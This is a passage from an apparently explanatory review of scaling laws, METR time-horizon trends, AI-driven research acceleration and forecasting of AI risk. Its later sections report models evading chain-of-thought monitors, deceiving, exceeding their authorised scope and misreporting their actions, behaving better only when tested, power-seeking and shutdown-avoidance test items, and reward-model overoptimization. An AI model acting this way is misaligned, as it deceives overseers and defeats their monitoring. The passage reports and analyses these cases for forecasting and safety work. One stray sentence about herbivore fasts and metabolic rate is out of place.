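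The researchers gave the logistic laws the true future loss, so the 3.56-point error comes entirely from the second step of the forecast. In practice, the error in predicted loss would add to it. The logistic laws' error was about four times higher for test runs that differed from the fitting runs in training data, size and architecture than for those that differed only in the random seed. One would expect this if each set of training data has its own conversion curve.

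The network had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the early scores of the run it was predicting, and the logistic laws were not. Those scores were very informative. On eight of ten groups of tasks, a version of the network that used only past scores beat one that also used average loss. The method needs the first fifth of the run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue training a large model but not whether to start.

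Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better proxy. They gave each model worked solutions written by stronger models and measured how well it predicted each token, for example by how often the next token was among its top five guesses. They then tried to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult tests. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.81 for a combination of the new measures. The low figure for loss doesn't contradict Mayilvahanan's result, because these models had different training data. In a separate test, the new measures roughly halved the error in forecasting scores over an 18-fold increase in compute.

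None of these methods fully solves the problem of small models that score near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a correct solution or a solution with some words hidden. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that could solve almost nothing alone. The researchers fitted one formula to both variables:

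score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃))

H is the amount of help, σ is the logistic function, F is a floor, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. One more unit of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). The hinted scores of small models therefore show what larger models might score without hints, and setting H to zero gives the forecast.

They tested this on the Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved 25.9 per cent. A hinted law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute predicted its score to within three percentage points. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same smaller models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target compute. Across all the model families and tests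 they report, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The improvement is large, but the ordinary curve was a weak baseline. The researchers concentrated on cases where some models in a family scored near zero, and in those cases the scores without hints barely constrain a curve. One such curve predicted almost 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent. The best Delphi forecasts also needed several training runs at most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The best forecasts also relied on a stronger model that had seen the solution and helped choose each token. No such model would exist for an ability new to every model, although the simpler hints need only a correct written solution.

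### Comparing designs and predicting abilities

For now, small experiments are better at showing which of two designs is more efficient than at predicting what a large model will be able to do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Small-Scale Experiments*, arguing that if the training data stay fixed, loss captures ability, so a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute. A developer can then choose between designs without knowing which abilities a given loss will bring. The weight decay results suggest that this argument needs checking for models that will be fine-tuned.

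They applied the method to an old question, whether a transformer should normalise its internal values before or after each layer's main calculation. Models of both kinds fell on the same curve of test accuracy against loss. Normalising before gave lower losses for the same compute within the range they tested, up to 134 million parameters. When they extrapolated beyond that range, normalising before stayed ahead if they assumed both designs had the same irreducible loss, but normalising after eventually overtook it if they assumed each had its own. The irreducible loss was also the least certain part of the fit. Separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes gave similar curves near the data but very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

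The method does not work for comparing training data, because changing the data changes how loss converts to ability. Krajewski's team saw an extreme case when they replaced a mixture of web text, code and mathematics with web text alone. Scores on general-knowledge tests still rose predictably with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed close to what guessing would produce.

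## Capability trends over calendar time

A scaling law relates a model's loss or test score to compute, but people who plan for future AI usually want dates. They can get a date by combining the law with a forecast of compute growth, or by extending a trend in ability over time. The second method needs less data, but it assumes that compute and everything else behind the trend will keep growing as before.

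### From compute to time

Suppose an ability y is a power law in compute, y = a·C^b, and compute grows by a factor of g every year, so that C = C₀·g^t after t years. Then

y = a·C₀^b·g^(bt)

Time is now in the exponent, so y grows exponentially. It rises by a factor of g^b each year and doubles every (log 2)/(b·log g) years. The trend is a straight line when y is plotted on a logarithmic axis against time on a linear one, and a change in either b or g bends it.

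In an invented example, a model can complete tasks that take a person one hour, compute grows fourfold a year, and b is 0.857, so the task length doubles every seven months. The table compares this with a case in which compute growth slows to twofold a year after year 3.

| Year | Compute (steady growth) | Task length | Compute (slower growth) | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour |
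| 3 | 64 | 35 hours | 64 | 35 hours |
| 4 | 256 | 116 hours | 128 | 64 hours |
| 5 | 1,024 | 380 hours | 256 | 116 hours |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,248 hours | 512 | 210 hours |

The slowdown lengthens the doubling time from seven months to 14, and by year 6, extrapolating the old trend overestimates the task length sixfold. The power law still holds exactly with or without the slowdown, so a model trained with 256 units of compute completes 116-hour tasks whether developers train it in year 4 or year 5.

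Developers also find methods that achieve the same result with less compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from these methods. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If training compute then stopped growing but researchers kept finding improvements just as fast, progress would continue at 44 per cent of its former rate (log 3/log 12).

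### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend over time comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the model takes. To estimate the horizon, METR has each model attempt many tasks several times and fits the curve

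p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1. This matches an observation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that models reach 80 per cent success on a given length of task about two doubling times after they reach 50 per cent.

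METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times. The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so someone already familiar with the work might need much less time.

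A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable kinds of work.

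### Changes in the doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table gives doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR reported them, and the yearly growth implied by the new estimates.

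| Models included | Original tasks | New tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

Time horizons have grown faster in recent years on both task sets, but how much faster depends on the tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks and 59 times on the new ones. The estimated growth rate across all years hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models.

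Part of the acceleration could come from using human time to measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which would have made progress look faster than it was. However, growth did not slow much afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which amounts to a doubling about every 113 days.

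*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slower than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024, but much faster than the average since 2019. Because the update also changed the tasks, the longer doubling time does not show that progress has slowed.

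The same update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Models at the edge of the task set

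Until the November update, METR had few tasks hard enough for the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6 it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In March, METR (2026) showed how much that estimate depended on its choice of tasks and curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to about seven hours, and other reasonable curves cut it by up to 35 per cent. Oddly, the estimated horizon also fell, from 12 hours to nine, when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's occasional failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

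The task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that four-fifths of experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction was roughly 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 0 to 60 per cent.

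The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope, whereas one that grows with task length would change the slope. Short fasts of large herbivores may have changed the slope for metabolic rate in this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled professionals, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

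### Task lengths inside AI companies

Horizons are much shorter in data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
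| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the middle of each band gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success falls off more gradually with task length in October. These figures are rough because the curves are fitted to only two bands and the 80 per cent horizons lie far outside them.

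*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue that METR's trend badly misrepresents both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. An estimate based on METR's measure gives the best models in September 2026 an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his figure for Google, about nine minutes.

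He is right that METR's horizons should not be read as the length of job a company can hand over. His argument about the speed of improvement is weaker because it depends on choosing an 80 per cent success rate. If one real task in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as unclear instructions or missing access, no model, however capable, can have a meaningful 80 per cent horizon. OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at 50 per cent, and could understate it if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

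*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a gap between test results and useful work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, although two of the six lead its index of general capabilities.

### Scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent

Most test scores have an upper limit, unlike time horizons. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, was 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 per cent for a model that could use tools. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues reported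 a best score of 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent 13 months later, a larger relative increase in less time.

Neither score can keep rising by the same number of points a month. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by an average of three points a month, and at that rate it would pass 100 per cent in less than nine months. The odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, are a more sensible scale because they have no upper limit. They rose 33-fold in 22 months on the exam and 27-fold in 13 months on the index. If the odds on the exam keep doubling every 4.4 months, as they did on average, successive doublings will take the score from 74 per cent to 85, then 92, then 96. The gain from each doubling would shrink from 11 points to four, even though the odds were growing at a constant rate.

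Scores that flatten near the top of a test may reflect the limit of the scale, or faulty questions that no model can answer correctly, so they are not evidence that AI progress is slowing. Scores in the middle of the range are more informative, but they still do not give a date for full automation, because the hardest projects in the Remote Labor Index may need abilities that the easier ones do not, and a single release can change the apparent trend. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent, half the score of Claude Fable 5.2.

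### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Several recent forecasts based on these trends predicted progress that was too slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest METR horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible acceleration and chose 24, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged by early March that her forecast was much too conservative, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's working-week horizon means 40 hours, the outcome by November was at her 80th percentile, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

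The 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon predicted when AI would complete one-month software tasks (167 hours of work). Its 80 per cent interval was mid-2028 to mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach about that length in mid-2027 after two more doublings at the current rate, a year before the interval's mid-2028 start.

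Another group measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon would reach seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though the model nearly saturates the test.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt still estimated that progress had sped up, with a doubling time of 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

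The slow forecasts relied heavily on a long history of slower growth. Extrapolating from a short recent period would have been more accurate in 2026, but that period includes few models and might reflect a temporary boost. Reinforcement learning may be one source of that boost, because it started as a small share of training compute and so could grow much faster than the total for a while.

### AI research done by AI

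AI could steepen the trend by speeding up AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) collects evidence that AI's role in this research is growing quickly. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Over the same summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most heavily increased their daily use from about $1,000 each to more than $7,000.

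Heavy use does not prove that research is going faster. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index that combines many tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

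Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling is real:

1. Effective compute depends on both training compute and better methods. If methods alone account for the acceleration, they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which is what follows if training compute had supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress.
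2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute does not speed up, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts it at 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour. This raises her estimate to about tenfold.

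Anthropic's staff informally estimate the gain at about 12-fold. Their agreement with Cotra's result is weaker support than it seems, because people judge their own productivity poorly and her result depends on an assumed exponent of one-half for labour. By the same formula, doubling the pace of new methods again would take four times as much labour, even before diminishing returns.

If research keeps speeding up, growth becomes faster than exponential. Suppose the horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40, and an infinite number would fit within 40 months. Since that is impossible, something must slow the process before then, but we cannot predict when from this pattern alone.

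Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but this finding covers only the conditions METR observed. OpenAI's figures suggest where a bottleneck might appear. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If AI made half of a project instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only twice as fast.

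### Power, chips and finance

Additional automated researchers still need compute for their experiments, and expanding the supply requires construction that takes years. According to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the International Energy Agency's outlook, data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. Grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment all limit how fast data centre capacity can grow.

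If electricity use doubles in five years, it grows by about 15 per cent a year. The compute used to train the largest models can grow much faster than that for a time. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, so their share could at most triple. If training compute grew fourfold a year from 2026 to 2030, it would rise 256-fold. Growth in electricity use would account for a factor of about 1.7, and a larger share for a factor of three at most. The remaining factor of about 50 would have to come from more efficient chips, longer training runs and a shift of compute towards training.

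Funding for AI could run short before electricity does. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Because data centres that are already built would remain, a fall in investment would affect the trend only after a delay, and the most recent measurements would give no warning of it.

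### Two readings of the same trends

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics persuaded him more than any trend line. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

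Patel accepts that AI has progressed most on problems with checkable answers and has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He argues that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, even if no one understands why they work. METR found that models produced nothing useful when designing evaluations, which is evidence against his argument because that work is also part of AI research.

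The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts are closer than their headline dates suggest, because full automation requires more than matching the best experts, and Erdil sees a significant chance of AI surpassing those experts within about two years.

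More data points on METR's trend would do little to settle the disagreement, because the trend could continue for years on checkable software tasks while AI remained poor at choosing what to work on. It would be more informative to test that ability directly, and to measure how fast research advances when labour grows but compute does not.

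## Forecasting risk from scaling trends

A modest error in a scaling law does little harm when a developer uses it to plan a training run, because loss changes little near the optimal model size. Loss also tends to change smoothly because it is averaged over many tokens. Risk forecasts, however, concern failures that might happen once in a million uses, abilities that become dangerous at some threshold, and which of several possible actions a model takes.

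The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. A developer who wrongly expects a dangerous ability spends time and money on unnecessary safeguards, while one who wrongly expects no such ability may release the model without safeguards it needs. If the second mistake is 50 times as bad, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of the ability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The decision therefore depends on the tail of the forecast, usually its least certain part.

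### Failure rates and the volume of use

A model can become safer per use while causing more harm in total. For example, if its average failure rate falls tenfold while use grows a hundredfold, the total number of failures rises tenfold.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Uses per day | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Expected failures per day | 10 | 100 |

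The same arithmetic applies to failures so severe that even one matters. If the expected number of such failures over a model's lifetime rises from 0.1 to 1, the chance of at least one rises from about 10 per cent to 63 per cent.

Ordinary testing cannot measure rates this low. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, a billion uses would produce three million failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

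### Usual and consistent performance

Far more common failures can also be hard to see in an average score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

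The last column below shows what the family score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 correct | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points on single answers and 29.4 points on whole families. All three models still do much better than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, because their failures cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

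These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The test also usually misses rare failures, since a model that fails a question 1 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance of getting it right on all six tries.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

If risk is concentrated in a few queries, a forecaster can study those queries instead of the average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this with samples far smaller than the number of queries a model receives after release. It works as follows:

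1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This probability can be above zero even if the behavior does not appear in a single answer.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high against the score, and fit a straight line.
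4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is approximately straight on this plot. If p_n is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, the line is equivalent to a power law:

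−ln p_n = k·n^(−c)

In an invented example, −ln p_n is 10 for n = 100 and falls by 30 per cent with every tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 134 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 31 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, at least one would produce the behavior in about 3 per cent of its sampled answers.

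Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they extrapolated misuse risk from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider set of tests, 72 per cent were that close. The average error in those tests was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more.

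Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, so this is a substantial advantage for the main method. The bell curve does worse because it mostly describes typical queries, which contain little information about the extreme ones.

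The researchers also forecast models' answers to multiple-choice questions, such as whether a model would seek power or avoid being taken offline. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no probability in the small sample had exceeded 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The tests covered at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six, twice the distance tested, though the researchers suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. The forecast would still rely on ten data points. In one of their experiments, the method tended to overestimate more as the distance grew.

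The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. This may not hold, because adversaries adapt to a model and ordinary users find new purposes for it. The method applies to one fixed model, so it can predict what happens when more people use that model but not how its successor will behave.

### A measured score that rises while quality falls

Sometimes the behavior a developer can measure is not the one that matters. To train a language model on human preferences, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) studies what happens when this optimization goes too far.

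"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality with people is expensive. The paper trains other reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimizes against them, and checks the results with the gold model. It measures the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which reflects how much the distribution of answers has changed from the starting model's.

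The study compared two methods. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The gold score R, measured relative to the start, followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

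The imitation's own score has a much lower β, so it keeps rising for longer. The table shows a made-up best-of-n example with α = 1, where β is 0.05 for the measured score and 0.25 for the true one.

| d | Answers to choose from | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 3.20 | 0.00 |

By d = 4, optimization has removed all of the real improvement, but the measured score has more than tripled since d = 1. A developer who saw only the measured score would have no reason to stop optimizing.

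The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for different sizes. A reversal can therefore follow a regular law. But estimating that law required the gold score, and when the true judgments come from people, developers can collect them for only a small share of answers. Even the fits to the measured score underestimated it when extended to high divergence.

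*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that work published in 2024 found a similar rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model, so the problem is not limited to one training method. It also notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore cannot use the original formulas to calculate how much more optimization a larger set of human judgments would support.

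### Alignment from one model to the next

Forecasting alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend, would require a measure that changes regularly with scale. Recent models have improved on some measures and got worse on others. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect safety restrictions and was significantly more robust against attempts to get around its safety training. But its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, had become harder to monitor, and under adversarial conditions the model could sometimes evade monitors designed to detect misbehavior. A single alignment score for the two models would depend on how one weighted these results.

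OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

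This case refutes the idea that each new model must be better aligned than the last, but it proves little else. It compares only two models, both from OpenAI, which may have changed the training data and methods between them as well as the amount of training, so it cannot show whether scale caused the decline. OpenAI found the problem before release, so the case supports the value of testing as much as it counts against the model. OpenAI later released a subsequent version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public.

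To learn whether alignment scales predictably, a developer could run the same tests on a series of increasingly large models trained with one recipe. But the tests might become less accurate as models grow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects stronger models to become more aware that they are being tested and current methods of auditing alignment to work less well. If larger models behaved better only during tests, their scores would improve with scale even though their behavior outside tests did not.

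### When developers test again

Developers' safety frameworks set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards and when to test for those abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training and before and after deployment as a common feature. Many of the policies also provide for halting development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

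Some frameworks have scheduled tests according to how much a model has improved since the last one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

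Intervals like these are safe only if abilities change little between tests. Loss usually changes slowly enough. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, four times the compute reduces the excess loss by about 22 per cent. The score on a task that requires many correct steps may change too much. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, raising compute from 1,000 to 4,000 units increases the score almost sixfold, from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent. A sharp break could also fall entirely between two tests, since it may be practically invisible at half the scale where it occurs.

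Developers can allow for this by acting before an ability reaches the dangerous level, much as drug developers set a first dose by dividing the estimated safe dose by a safety factor. The margin must cover the most the ability could plausibly grow before the next test, so choosing it also requires extrapolation.

Fixed calendar intervals have a similar weakness. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework has OpenAI reassess its model reports every six months. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will more than triple between reassessments.

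Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. A test after training may therefore come too late for Critical abilities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, when developers must rely on forecasts from smaller models.

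In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on such a threshold without a clear measurement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI expanded testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that later that month the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting the framework. It restarted a large run on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. Treating an uncertain result as a positive one makes sense when missing a danger would do much more harm than a delay.

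OpenAI has since moved some reviews earlier, and now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper acknowledges that "emergent complexity at each new level" of capability makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

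### Limits based on loss, and waiting periods

In a November 2026 essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and promise not to pass them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. The essay uses perplexity, the exponential of the loss. OpenAI published its own loss figures, given as logarithms of perplexity, for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

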